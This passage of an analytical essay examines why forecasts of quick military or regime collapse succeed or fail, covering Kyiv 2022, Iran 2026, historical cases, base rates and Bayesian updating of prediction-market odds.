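Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, replied that a country's resistance depends on will and capacity, which are both hard to analyse. Her staff were looking at new methods. Berrier said that the agencies had never concluded that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight, but had doubted Ukraine's capacity to face a Russian force of that size. King answered that they had never concluded that Ukrainians had the will, either. Berrier's own view seems to have been more pessimistic than the agencies'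 formal one. Gustafson and colleagues quote him as admitting that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment".

How much this mattered depends on how strong an analyst thought Russia was. Suppose Kyiv would fall 90% of the time if its defenders lost heart and 30% of the time if they fought hard. An analyst who thinks the two equally likely would put the chance that the city falls at 60%. If she becomes 90% sure that the defenders will fight hard, her forecast drops to 36%. But if she thinks Russia is strong enough to take Kyiv 80% of the time even against a hard fight, the same change of mind lowers her forecast only from 85% to 81%.

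By Berrier's account, the agencies misjudged Ukraine's capacity to fight rather than its will. The Just Security article fits this account, since it predicted that Ukrainian units would fight bravely and still lose. But other analysts doubted Ukraine's will to fight, writing that it had a weak national identity or that people in some regions might put up with a Russian occupation. When King asked whether the will to fight had been important, Berrier said, "I think it has been everything." If so, the agencies could not have estimated Ukraine's capacity properly without considering its will. Berrier also told the hearing that Ukraine, with a third of Russia's population, was now better able to produce trained and motivated soldiers.

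Nobody can measure morale in advance the way they can count tanks, and the evidence before the invasion was mixed. Ukraine gave up Crimea almost without a fight in 2014, but later that year its citizens formed some 50 volunteer battalions. Even soldiers may not know whether they will fight until the shooting starts, and their choice depends partly on whether they expect others to stay. The United States reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. If he had accepted, officials and soldiers who stayed might have left too, and Ukraine's collapse would now look predictable.

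American agencies also had poor access to the people who could have helped them judge. Haines told the senators that the agencies probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian one. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, an opinion article, explains that US agencies do not generally collect intelligence on friendly countries. It calls analysts' certainty about Russia's strength and Ukraine's weakness odd, because Americans had worked with Ukrainian units and had no access to Russian ones.

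Russia had many agents inside Ukraine's government, yet it made a worse mistake than Western analysts did. Its intelligence services found that many Ukrainians were unhappy with their politicians, and Putin seems to have taken this as a sign that they would not resist. But officials who contradicted him risked humiliation or worse, so his confidence does little to excuse the Western analysts who shared it.

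### The case for the analysts

Analysts of the Russian military replied that they had assessed the army correctly and that Putin had then misused it. One of them, a former National Security Council staff member, argued that Moscow's false beliefs about Ukraine set the stage for failure. His paper, *Start with the Political* (2022), was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It separates failures caused by the circumstances of this invasion from those inherent in the Russian army, and warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian power. CNAS's *Strange Debacle* (2022) describes the original war plan as lunacy. The plan did not match Russia's strategy, doctrine, exercises or earlier operations, and it did not even put one commander in charge.

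If this is right, an analyst who knew Russian doctrine well would have been more likely to get the forecast wrong, because she would have expected the army to follow that doctrine. The army's four days of supplies are good evidence for the argument, since an army that expects a hard fight brings more. Russia also did better elsewhere, advancing quickly in the south, and at the peak it held 27% of Ukraine, including the territory it had taken in 2014.

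Cohen and O'Brien answer that many of the failures had little to do with Putin. Infantry ambushed armoured columns that had no proper protection, and the supply system would have struggled with any plan. They found no evidence that the general staff had objected to attacking from so many directions. I also think a war forecast has to include the chance that leaders choose a bad plan.

American intelligence agencies learned in October 2021 that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in three days. An analyst could have asked what an army that expected to win so quickly would not bring with it.

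Another defence of the forecasts is that the result was close. If the Russians had seized Hostomel intact on the first day, or killed Zelensky on the first night, the government might have fallen and the forecasts would have looked wise. Judging a forecast by its outcome rather than by what the forecaster could have known is called outcome bias. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry.

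Suppose one forecaster gave Kyiv a 90% chance of falling within a month and another gave it 50%. The city's survival was five times as likely under the second forecast as under the first (0.5 against 0.1), which is a good reason to trust the second forecaster more. If the first had said 60%, the ratio would be only 1.25, and Kyiv's survival would be weaker evidence than the attackers' announcement in the town example. The analysts who wrote "could" gave no number, so this calculation can't be done for their forecasts.

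Cohen and O'Brien reject the idea that the analysts were nearly right. They doubt that a Russian column would have done well in a large, hostile city full of armed civilians, and they note that luck could also have favoured Ukraine more. More importantly, analysts had also predicted how Russia would win. Many of them expected missiles to cripple Ukraine's air defences in the first hours and its army to break within weeks. A single setback at an airport does not explain why Ukrainian air defences were still working two weeks later, or why Russia also failed to take Kharkiv, near the Russian border.

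Some scholars doubt that anyone could have forecast the war much better. Rutland cites Bettina Renz, an expert on the Russian military, who thinks it unrealistic to expect accurate forecasts of how a war will unfold. She thinks the bigger problem was that, after Russia annexed Crimea, Western opinion swung from dismissing the country to treating it as all-powerful. The political scientist Paul Poast argues that the start, course and end of wars are all hard to predict, and that Ukraine was no exception.

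They are probably right that no method would have reliably predicted the Russian withdrawal. But as Cohen and O'Brien point out, this is a poor defence of the forecasts, because analysts who believed war was unpredictable should have sounded less certain. The failure did not make experts much humbler either. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 of them whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, yet 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

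Critics also accuse Cohen and O'Brien of wanting to discredit people who opposed full support for Ukraine. Neither is a specialist on Russia, and both were already calling for analysts to account for their errors in the spring of 2022, more than two years before they published their study. They therefore probably picked the most embarrassing quotations. But the quotations are dated and anyone can look them up, so Cohen and O'Brien's motives do not make the forecasts any better.

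Their motives matter more for their claim that the forecasts delayed weapons for Ukraine, which is harder to check. Some analysts did argue that Western arms would make no difference, and *Foreign Policy* ran an article with almost that title in January 2022. But officials also worried that Russia might capture the weapons. And a gloomy forecast can make weapons seem more urgent. Several lawmakers who heard about Milley's estimate complained that the administration had been slow to help, and in London, intelligence about the coming invasion strengthened the case for sending anti-tank missiles.

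### What the forecasters could have known

Outsiders could hardly have known some of the facts that decided the battle, such as how few supplies the Russian columns would carry or that Zelensky would stay. Berrier told the senators that his agency had seen Russia's reforms and its earlier wars from the outside, but not the "hollow force" within, which lacked good sergeants and well-trained leaders. Failing to foresee exactly how the Russian attack would break down was not an avoidable mistake.

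Other available facts included the size of the force on the border, which the *Financial Times* had printed in December, and the marshes north of Kyiv, which maps showed. On 19 January an article from RAND, an American research organisation, noted that 92% of Russia's air force pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, but that they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences, which they would have to do over Ukraine. The article still predicted that Russia would overwhelm those defences.

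Western soldiers had also been training Ukrainian troops for years. According to Strachan, British officials filed the trainers' reports separately as a matter of defence cooperation, so nobody used them to judge how well Ukraine would fight. Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, two retired American generals, were more optimistic about Ukraine than most analysts. Their success proves little by itself, because some forecasters will always turn out to be right. But officers who had worked with Ukrainian units had seen evidence that the Russia specialists lacked, and asking them would have been easy.

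A careful forecaster who used all of this might still have thought Kyiv more likely to fall than not. Russia had far more aircraft and missiles, and Ukraine had lost Crimea in 2014 with hardly a shot fired. She might have given the city a 15% chance of falling within three days, a 40% chance of falling later that spring, and a 45% chance of holding out. These figures are debatable, but forecasters could have avoided giving so little weight to the chance that Kyiv would hold out. Governments that took that chance seriously would have had a reason to ask, before the invasion, what Ukraine would need if it was still fighting in April.

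## Are forecasts of quick collapse usually wrong?

People who warn against forecasts of quick collapse usually cite the soldiers of 1914 who expected to be home by Christmas and the officials who predicted in 1941 that the Soviet Union would fall within a few weeks. They can now add Kyiv in 2022 and Iran in 2026. But France fell in six weeks in 1940, when hardly anyone expected it, and Kabul fell to the Taliban within days in 2021. Someone who knew only those two cases would conclude that experts are too slow to predict a collapse.

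### Home by Christmas

A newspaper article of 30 December 1914, *How Long?*, collected predictions of how long the First World War would last. The Kaiser had told his soldiers that it would end "before the leaves begin to fall". People in England had fairly widely believed that the fighting would stop by Christmas. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, had spoken of three years.

By December 1914, some optimists had already moved their forecast of the war's end to February. On 12 December The Spectator (1914) printed a letter from a reader who wanted the censor to stop provincial newspapers from running items such as "Over by February!". That item came from a correspondent whose friends had received a ten-minute visit from a relative on the army staff in France.

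Many civilians expected a short war in 1914, but the men who planned it were much less sure. 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) counts the "short war illusion" of political and military leaders among the myths that recent historians have overturned. Alfred von Schlieffen, who ran the German general staff until 1906, was convinced Germany could beat France within a few weeks. But his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, came to expect a long war whether or not Schlieffen's plan succeeded, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. Kitchener's volunteers signed up for three years or the duration of the war.

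Moltke's army still planned to win quickly. The National Interest's *The Great War* explains that a quick victory was the only way to keep the war short, and that Germany in particular feared being caught between the French and Russian armies and a British blockade. A general who gives himself a 30% chance of winning a short war and a 10% chance of winning a long one should plan for the short one, even though he expects the plan to fail. So a war plan is weak evidence of what its author expects to happen.

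People expected a short war partly for economic reasons. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, thought that a war among the great powers would bring a complete collapse of European credit and industry, and many people concluded that nobody could afford to fight for long. They underestimated how much governments could borrow. The armies also ran short of shells within months, so their governments had evidently prepared for a short war, even if the generals feared a long one.

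### Six weeks for the Soviet Union

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Forecasts made that summer were more precise than those of 1914 but much less accurate.

| Date in 1941 | Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Diplomats in Moscow, as the British ambassador told the war cabinet | The Soviet Union could hold out for three or four weeks |
| June | British War Office, advising the BBC | Broadcasts should not suggest that resistance would last more than six weeks |
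| Late June | Frank Knox, US navy secretary | Germany would need six weeks to two months |
| 23 June | Henry Stimson, US war secretary | Germany would need one to three months |
| 3 July | Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, in his diary | Germany had probably won the campaign within two weeks |

Halder added on 3 July that the fighting would go on for many more weeks because of the country's size and the stubborn resistance. On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had underestimated "the Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 Soviet divisions, he wrote, but had already counted 360, and whenever they destroyed a dozen, the Soviets put up another dozen. The Soviet army fought on for almost four years and took Berlin. German intelligence had similarly underestimated the RAF in 1940.

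The forecasters had reasons for their pessimism. Stalin had shot or imprisoned many of his senior officers, and his army had struggled against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Germany had just beaten France in six weeks. German troops got close to Moscow by December 1941, so a forecast that the city might fall would have been sensible. The forecasters were wrong to assume that the Soviet Union would stop fighting when its first armies were gone.

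A few people did better. Joseph Davies, a former American ambassador to Moscow, predicted that the Red Army's resistance would amaze the world. Churchill's record is less clear. His private secretary's diary records him predicting on the eve of the invasion that Russia would be defeated. The same secretary also recalled him offering odds of 500 to 1, at about the same time, that the Russians would still be fighting two years later, and biographers have preferred that account.

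### Four to five weeks in Iran

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump told *The New York Times* that "we intended four to five weeks". *How long will the Iran war last?* (Sherman, 2026) lists what Trump and Hegseth said afterwards. On 2 March Hegseth mentioned "Four weeks, two weeks, six weeks" in a single answer. On 11 March Trump told a crowd in Kentucky that the war had been over in the first hour, and by 26 March his original estimate had become four to six weeks. ABC News (2026) also lists "four weeks -- or less" and "as long as necessary", the second of which no outcome could contradict.

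The best-known of these forecasts was nearly right about how long the bombing would last but wrong about victory. Oman Observer's *Trump says war could last 4 to 5 weeks* (2026) reports that the military intended to keep up its assault for that long if necessary. According to *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi, 2026), the intensive bombing lasted from 28 February to a ceasefire on 8 April, which is about five and a half weeks. But Trump also talked as if the war would then be won, and it was not. Steven Cook, in *The Iran War at Six Months* (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers, 2026), writes that Trump expected victory in four to six weeks and made a major miscalculation about Iran's willingness to resist.

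Forecasts of peace did no better. After the two governments reached an agreement in June, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) wrote in *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* about the troubles the regime would face at home. Less than four weeks later, Trump declared the ceasefire over, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*.

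In early December the Iranian government was still in power, and the US Navy was blockading its ports. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran's top security official called seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, and that Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Trump wrote of the war in a 3 December post, "We could end it very quickly".

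Some officials hoped that Iranians would overthrow their government. Ynetnews' *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* relays a *New York Times* investigation into David Barnea, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to American officials, he told Prime Minister Netanyahu before the war that Israel could quickly stir up opposition, which might bring the government down. Trump told Iranians that their government would be "yours to take". Many American officials and analysts in Israel's military intelligence doubted that civilians would rise up while they were being bombed.

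The Jerusalem Post reports instead that Barnea told the Israeli cabinet regime change would most likely take a year. Both accounts rely on unnamed people. The newspaper suspects that aides to Netanyahu or Trump, or army officers, were shifting the blame to Mossad. Mossad's friends would also have had a reason to supply a more cautious version once the quick uprising had failed to appear. Both accounts could be true, because Barnea could have expected riots within days and the fall of the government within a year. If he did say a year, his forecast runs until the end of February 2027 and has not yet failed.

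The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had been more pessimistic. In February it judged that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders. It saw no united opposition ready to take over and expected the establishment to preserve continuity. The assessment has not been published, and *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) relies on two anonymous sources.

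Their story appeared on 9 March, the day after Iran's clerics replaced the dead supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with his son. Officials have more reason to leak a secret forecast that is coming true than one that is failing, so the leak is good evidence that the council was right about Iran but weak evidence that it is usually right. About 12 days into the war, American intelligence was still consistently finding that the regime was not in danger of imminent collapse, according to the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence report suggests Iranian regime is not at risk*.

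Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that foreign attacks let an unpopular government pose as the nation's defender, and that its opponents hesitate to mobilise during a war. The officials cited by Ynetnews stressed fear of the security forces, who had killed thousands of protesters in January. If patriotism had been the main obstacle, protests should have become more likely once the heavy bombing stopped in April. There was still no uprising by December, which points more towards fear, though the blockade and occasional strikes may have sustained the patriotic effect.

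Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* notes that killing leaders is far simpler than fomenting an uprising. Mossad reportedly hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to follow Khamenei's movements. That success may have made its other promises sound more reliable than they were, but cameras can't show whether a crowd will come out. According to a diplomatic cable described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials discussing Israel's hopes for an uprising in March already called the regime "stubborn".

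### Faster than expected

Experts have been just as wrong in the other direction.

| Case | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | In September 1939 Britain planned for a war of at least three years | France signed an armistice 43 days after the German attack |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, estimated about 1,000 to 4,100 American dead | About 150 Americans, and about 240 coalition soldiers in all, died in combat |
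| Kabul, 2021 | On 11 August a US official, citing intelligence, said that the Taliban could isolate the city in 30 days and take it in 90 | The city fell on 15 August |
| Syria, 2024 | Most governments thought President Bashar al-Assad had won the civil war | He fled 11 days after a rebel offensive began |

In 1940 France had more tanks and guns than Germany, and many German generals dreaded the attack. On 15 May, five days after it began, the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, telephoned Churchill to say that France was beaten. Reynaud was as well placed as anyone to know, and the admission went against his own interest. By his own account, Churchill answered that offensives always ran down after a while, and recalled how the Germans had halted in March 1918. Like Hume's Indian prince, who doubted reports of frost because he had never seen it, Churchill was judging from his own limited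 experience.

In 1991 American politicians underestimated how quickly Iraq's army would collapse, then expected its government to fall much sooner than it did. In January the coalition preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait faced a large army that had fought Iran for eight years, and Senator Edward Kennedy warned of 3,000 American casualties a week, including 700 dead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraqi soldiers surrendered by the tens of thousands. American leaders then expected Saddam Hussein to fall, probably in a coup, but he ruled for another 12 years.

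The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, though many of them did not exist. On 8 July 2021 President Biden called it "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. But about two dozen American diplomats in Kabul warned in a cable on 13 July that the government could collapse soon after American troops left. It collapsed even sooner, before the last troops had gone.

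Assad's government in Syria outlasted early forecasts of its collapse, then fell unexpectedly. In December 2011 Ehud Barak, the Israeli defence minister, said it would fall within a few weeks, and a US State Department official compared Assad to a "dead man walking". He lasted 13 more years. In 2023 the Arab League readmitted Syria, and some European governments began to restore relations. When rebels advanced in November 2024, they took Aleppo in about three days, though Assad's army had needed four years to win it back. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December and lost power on 8 December.

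### Why the famous cases cannot give a failure rate

Famous mistakes are not a random sample of forecasts. Suppose analysts make 100 forecasts of quick collapse and 60 come true. Writers later mention only 3 of the successes, because successes need no explanation, but 20 of the 40 failures. Readers then conclude that such forecasts are wrong 87% of the time, although most were right. Cohen and O'Brien's study of the Kyiv forecasts covers one famous failure, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

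Some forecasts of quick collapse have been right. In the spring of 1967 the CIA told President Johnson that Israel would defeat its Arab neighbours within two weeks, and it took six days. In February 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said that a war with Iraq could last "six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." American troops took Baghdad three weeks after the invasion began, but they went on fighting in Iraq for more than eight years. Rumsfeld's forecast could therefore be counted as right or wrong, depending on whether it is judged by the defeat of Saddam Hussein's army or by the length of the whole war.

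Choosing examples on both sides does not show how often forecasts of quick collapse fail. The table's four surprises equal in number the failures of 1914, 1941, 2022 and 2026, but another writer could have picked six of one and two of the other. Calculating a failure rate would require a complete record of forecasts, including the dull and forgotten ones, and nobody has compiled one for wars. Statistics on the wars themselves are easier to find.

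### How long wars last and who wins them

A base rate is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. In March 2022, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS used Uppsala's conflict data since 1946 to calculate base rates for how long wars last. He found that 26% of wars between states ended within a month and another 25% within a year. Those that lasted more than a year went on for over a decade on average, often with only sporadic fighting. Uppsala's threshold for counting a conflict is low, so his figures include many border clashes that few people would call wars.

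In *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996), D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found that rough terrain and an even balance of forces prolonged wars, and that the armies' strategies mattered more than whether the countries were democracies. After allowing for such differences, they found that the time a war had already lasted did not in itself make it more or less likely to end. Long wars tend to continue because the wars that are easy to end have already ended. Jensen's figure of a decade is therefore what one should expect from the difficult wars that remain after the first year.

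A short war is also much more common than a quick collapse, since many short wars end in a ceasefire that leaves both governments in place. Jensen's 26% is therefore a rough upper limit for the prior probability that a country will collapse within a month. That gives odds of 26 to 74, or about 0.35. To reach 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 26, slightly stronger than the defenders' admission in the town example. A great superiority in tanks and aircraft is relevant evidence, but the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Iran all survived attackers that had it. A forecast of 90% on that basis is probably too high, though 30% or 40% might be reasonable when the target is a weak neighbour.

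Figures on how often states win the wars they start vary with the definition of winning. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that only 26% of the states that started wars after 1945 achieved their goals. The figure rose to 32% if success meant only defeating the enemy's armed forces. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that, in wars since 1816, democracies won 93% of those they started and other governments about 60%.

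Much of the difference comes from what the scholars counted. Reiter and Stam left out draws, which Lebow treated as failures, and included the nineteenth century, when initiators did better. The war with Iran shows how much the definition of success matters. Al-Shalchi reports that the bombing destroyed Iran's small air force and virtually all of its navy, so the attackers could claim victory over those forces, while the government they had hoped to bring down has stayed in power. Neither study measured speed, so an attacker who takes four years to win counts as a success in both.

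Only about one autocratic regime in 20 fell each year from 1946 to 2010, according to data compiled by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. At that rate a regime has about an even chance of surviving 13 years (0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51), as Assad's did after 2011. The chance that it falls in one particular stretch of 11 days is about one in 660. Civil war surely raised the risk for Assad, but nobody should expect an analyst to have predicted the fortnight in which he fell. An analyst who said in 2024 that his position was secure for years to come made a more serious mistake.

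### Are leaders too optimistic about war?

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger. He collected hopeful predictions by leaders on both sides of wars since 1700, which could not all have been right. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that leaders are this optimistic because people generally overrate themselves. He and his colleagues later tested the idea in a laboratory game in which players led fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Players who expected to do best were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks.

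Blainey studied wars, however, and leaders who expect to lose often make concessions instead of fighting. Suppose 100 governments are each considering an invasion, and each really has a 50% chance of a quick victory. Half of them estimate the chance at 70% and half at 30%, so their estimates are right on average. Only the governments that estimate 70% invade. They expect 35 quick victories among them and get 25. A historian who reads their papers will find that attackers were too optimistic, although governments in general were not.

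This makes over-optimism partly an effect of who chooses to fight. An attacker's forecast still deserves less trust, because the attack shows that the forecaster was among the hopeful. That reason for doubt does not apply to an outsider who would have published a forecast whether or not it was optimistic.

Leaders can also go to war without optimism. Moltke was already gloomy. In 1940 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told Japan's prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year against the United States but had no confidence after that. The United States won at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders went to war partly because they thought waiting would be worse.

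### Testing the usual explanations

Wishful thinking explains only some failed forecasts of collapse, though commentators usually blame it. It fits Iran in 2026 and Halder in July 1941. But British and American officials in 1941 hoped that the Soviet Union would hold out and still gave it only weeks, and Western analysts who expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022 sympathised with it. In the Gulf War even the attackers expected far heavier losses than they suffered. People who must prepare for the worst have a reason to forecast it, since a general who runs out of hospital beds gets more blame than one who has too many. Wishful thinking also helps to explain the forecast for Kabul, but there it favoured survival, because American officials wanted the government they had paid for to last.

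False analogies explain more of the cases. In 1940 Churchill thought of 1918 when he faced a new kind of attack, and a year later forecasters judged Russia by what had happened to France. On 1 March 2026 Trump suggested that Iran might go the way of Venezuela, where the United States had removed only the top leader, and he was still bringing up Venezuela in December. But all forecasters reason from earlier cases, including those who turn out to be right, so we can always find a bad analogy behind a failed forecast. The explanation would be useful only if it let us identify the bad analogy beforehand.

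The most popular explanation for failed forecasts is that analysts count weapons and ignore morale, but knowing that morale matters does not tell a forecaster whether it will hold. Morale clearly mattered in Afghanistan, where many soldiers had gone without pay or food, and in Syria, where the government raised soldiers' pay four days before it fell. France is a less clear example, because tens of thousands of its soldiers were killed in six weeks, and many historians blame its slow and badly placed command more than a lack of courage.

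The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why group behavior can be so hard to predict, using the example of a crowd that might riot. The same arithmetic applies to an army that might run away. Imagine 100 soldiers, each of whom flees once a certain number of others have fled. The first flees whatever happens, the second after one other has fled, the third after two, and so on up to 99. The first soldier leaves, the second follows, and soon the whole army has gone. But if the second soldier waits until two others have fled, the first flees, nobody follows, and 99 soldiers stay at their posts.

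Two armies could show almost the same morale in interviews even if one would collapse in an afternoon and the other would not. The economist Timur Kuran argued similarly that before the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, people hid their real opinions until enough others had shown theirs. If armies and governments work like this, forecasters can often see that one is fragile but seldom when it will break, so a forecast that it will collapse within a narrow range of dates will usually fail, even if the forecaster understood the country well.

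Some warning signs may still be visible, and the loss of foreign support looks like one of them. In 1988 American intelligence judged that the communist government of Afghanistan would not long survive the Soviet withdrawal, even with continued Soviet help. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but Moscow kept sending weapons, food and cash, and the government lasted until April 1992, a few months after the supplies stopped. South Vietnam lost much of its American aid in 1974. North Vietnam's leaders then planned to win the war in 1976, and were surprised to take Saigon in April 1975. When Assad fell in Syria in 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him.

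In each of these collapses, defenders could also surrender to an enemy army on the ground. The Taliban made deals with local commanders, often before the fighting reached them. Iran's soldiers had no comparable force to surrender to in 2026. Netanyahu himself said that "You can't do revolutions from the air", and Trump had advised Kurdish groups in Iraq against marching into Iran. The pattern rests on a few cases, and it is easy to find warning signs after a government has fallen.

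The United States is now trying to cut off Iran's money. Cook thinks Trump may be overstating what more economic pain can achieve, since most Iranians were already poor before the war and the men who defend the government have shown they will kill to keep it in power. Given what happened in Kabul and Damascus, it seems worth watching whether Iran can still pay those men.

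## How quickly should a forecast move as reports arrive?

Someone who expects a city or government to fall has to decide how much to change that forecast each day it holds out. The Russian attack on Kyiv left a good record of people doing this. Users of Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, kept revising their forecasts of whether Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by 1 April 2022. The site publishes a median of these forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

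| Date in 2022 | Chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Up to 90% |
| 26 February | 78%, then 72% after news that Ukrainians had driven back Russian paratroopers |
| 28 February | 69% |
| 3 March | 60% |
| 14 March | 14% |
| 21 March | 2% |

The last figure comes from *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Kagan, Barros and Hird wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 3* that Ukraine had won the battle.

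Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had noticed a week earlier that the odds were falling almost every day. Alexander (2022), in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, compared this with a share price that drops for twenty days running. Investors should eventually expect the next drop and sell at once, which would end the pattern. If forecasters could see that their estimate kept falling, why didn't they lower it all the way immediately?

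Alexander first suspected the website's method, since old answers stay in the median and a few newcomers each day could drag it down slowly. But on Polymarket, where people bet real money, the odds that Zelensky would no longer be president on 22 April also fell, from 63% to 20% in two weeks. He considered four other explanations. Ukraine might have had a long run of independent lucky days, or forecasters might have been gradually gathering evidence that Russia was weak. Forecasters might have been too slow to change their minds. Or they might have reacted too strongly to each extra day of Ukrainian propaganda.

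### Why a good forecast has no expected trend

Evidence has to be able to move a forecast both ways, just as it does a belief about a captured town. If a forecaster expects her estimate to be lower tomorrow on average, she already has a reason to lower it today. With *p* for the forecast and *t* for the day, the condition is:

*p* on day *t* = expected value of *p* on day *t* + 1, given everything known on day *t*

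Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property restricts only the average change, so a forecast can be very likely to drop a little as long as it has a small chance of rising a lot.

A reader made this point with an atom of iodine-131 in a reply that Alexander added to his post. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays in about eight days, so a single atom has a 94% chance of decaying within 32 days. If it is still intact after 16 days, the chance that it will decay by day 32 is 75%, and after 24 days it is 50%. The forecast falls every day until the atom decays, when it jumps to 100%. Economists call this pattern the peso problem. For years investors earned more on Mexican deposits than on American ones, and the extra return looked riskless until Mexico devalued the peso in 1976.

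If an event has a constant hazard rate, its chance of happening on a given day, if it has not happened already, never changes. This explains only part of the drop in the Kyiv forecast. On 28 February, with 32 days left, the forecast was a 69% chance that the city would fall, which implied a hazard rate of about 3.6% a day. At that rate the forecast should still have been 48% on 14 March, with 18 days left, but it was 14%. The forecasters must also have lowered their estimate of the hazard rate.

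### A city that may be under attack from a weak army

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the attackers are strong, with a 10% chance of taking the city each day, and a 20% chance that they are weak, with a 0.5% chance each day. A strong army would take the city within 30 days with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, and a weak one with a probability of 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%. Her forecast that the city will fall within 30 days is therefore 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 14%, or 79%.

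Ten days pass and the city has not fallen. A strong army would fail to take it in that time 35% of the time, and a weak one 95% of the time. The odds that the army is strong therefore fall from 80:20 to about 28:19, which lowers the probability from 80% to 59%. Only 20 days remain in her forecast period, so she now puts the chance that the city falls by the end of it at 56%.

| Days without a fall | Chance that the army is strong | Chance that the city falls by day 30 |
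|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 79% |
| 10 | 59% | 56% |
| 20 | 35% | 26% |
| 25 | 25% | 12% |

This forecaster has made no mistake, though her forecast drops every day the city survives. At the start, there was a 53% chance that the city would fall within ten days, which would raise her forecast to 100%, and a 47% chance that it would survive, which would lower her forecast to 56%. The weighted average of the two is 79%, her starting forecast.

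Following Alexander's suggestion to get ahead of the trend would be an error here. If the forecaster moved straight from 56% to 26% on day 10 because the forecast seems to be heading there, she would be ignoring a 41% chance that the city falls before day 20. Long runs of drops are also not rare in this model. The forecast drops twenty times in a row whenever the city survives twenty days, which has a 28% chance.

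Another day of survival is evidence that a city will hold only if the city could have fallen that day. If the attackers need three weeks to bring up their guns, their failure to take the city in the first week is little evidence of weakness. Under a complete siege, the city's daily chance of falling may even rise as food and ammunition run out. Mariupol's last defenders surrendered in May 2022, so a forecaster who had lowered the city's chance of falling each day in March would have been badly wrong.

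### Was it learning or slowness?

A falling forecast alone does not show whether the forecaster was careful or slow. Any forecast that ends at zero must have fallen from wherever it started, and Alexander singled out the Kyiv question because its forecast had moved so much.

The best test needs many questions, including some about cities that fell. When careful forecasters give cities a 56% chance of falling, about 56% of those cities should fall. If the forecasters are slow to accept that attacks are failing, fewer will. Across all the questions, yesterday's change in a forecast should also not help predict today's. In the model, this holds only if the test includes the sudden jumps when cities fall, because forecasts for surviving cities always keep dropping.

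The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) devised a test based on how far a forecast moves. They square each change in the probability *p* and add up the squares. If the forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the total should on average equal the reduction in *p* × (1 − *p*), a measure of uncertainty that reaches zero when the answer is known. The total is larger than this for people who overreact and often smaller for people who update too slowly.

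Nobody can run these tests on Kyiv alone, but other odds from the same weeks give some clues. In mid-March a real-money market put the chance that the city would fall by April at 9%, while Metaculus had 14%, so the Metaculus median may have lagged a little. Metaculus users also lowered their odds that Russia would control the city on 1 June, from about 72% in early March to 39% by the middle of the month. Eleven weeks still remained, so the drop was far too large to be explained by the shorter time left. By the end of March, after Russia had said it would reduce its operations around Kyiv, they gave 3%. Metaculus resolved *Will Russia control Kyiv on June 1, 2022?* as no.

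Much of the important evidence had arrived in the first week, when it became clear that Ukraine's army would fight, Zelensky would stay and Russian supplies were in trouble. Yet the odds were still 60% on 3 March. This looks slow, though people who had just seen two conflicting sets of war reports had some reason to wait.

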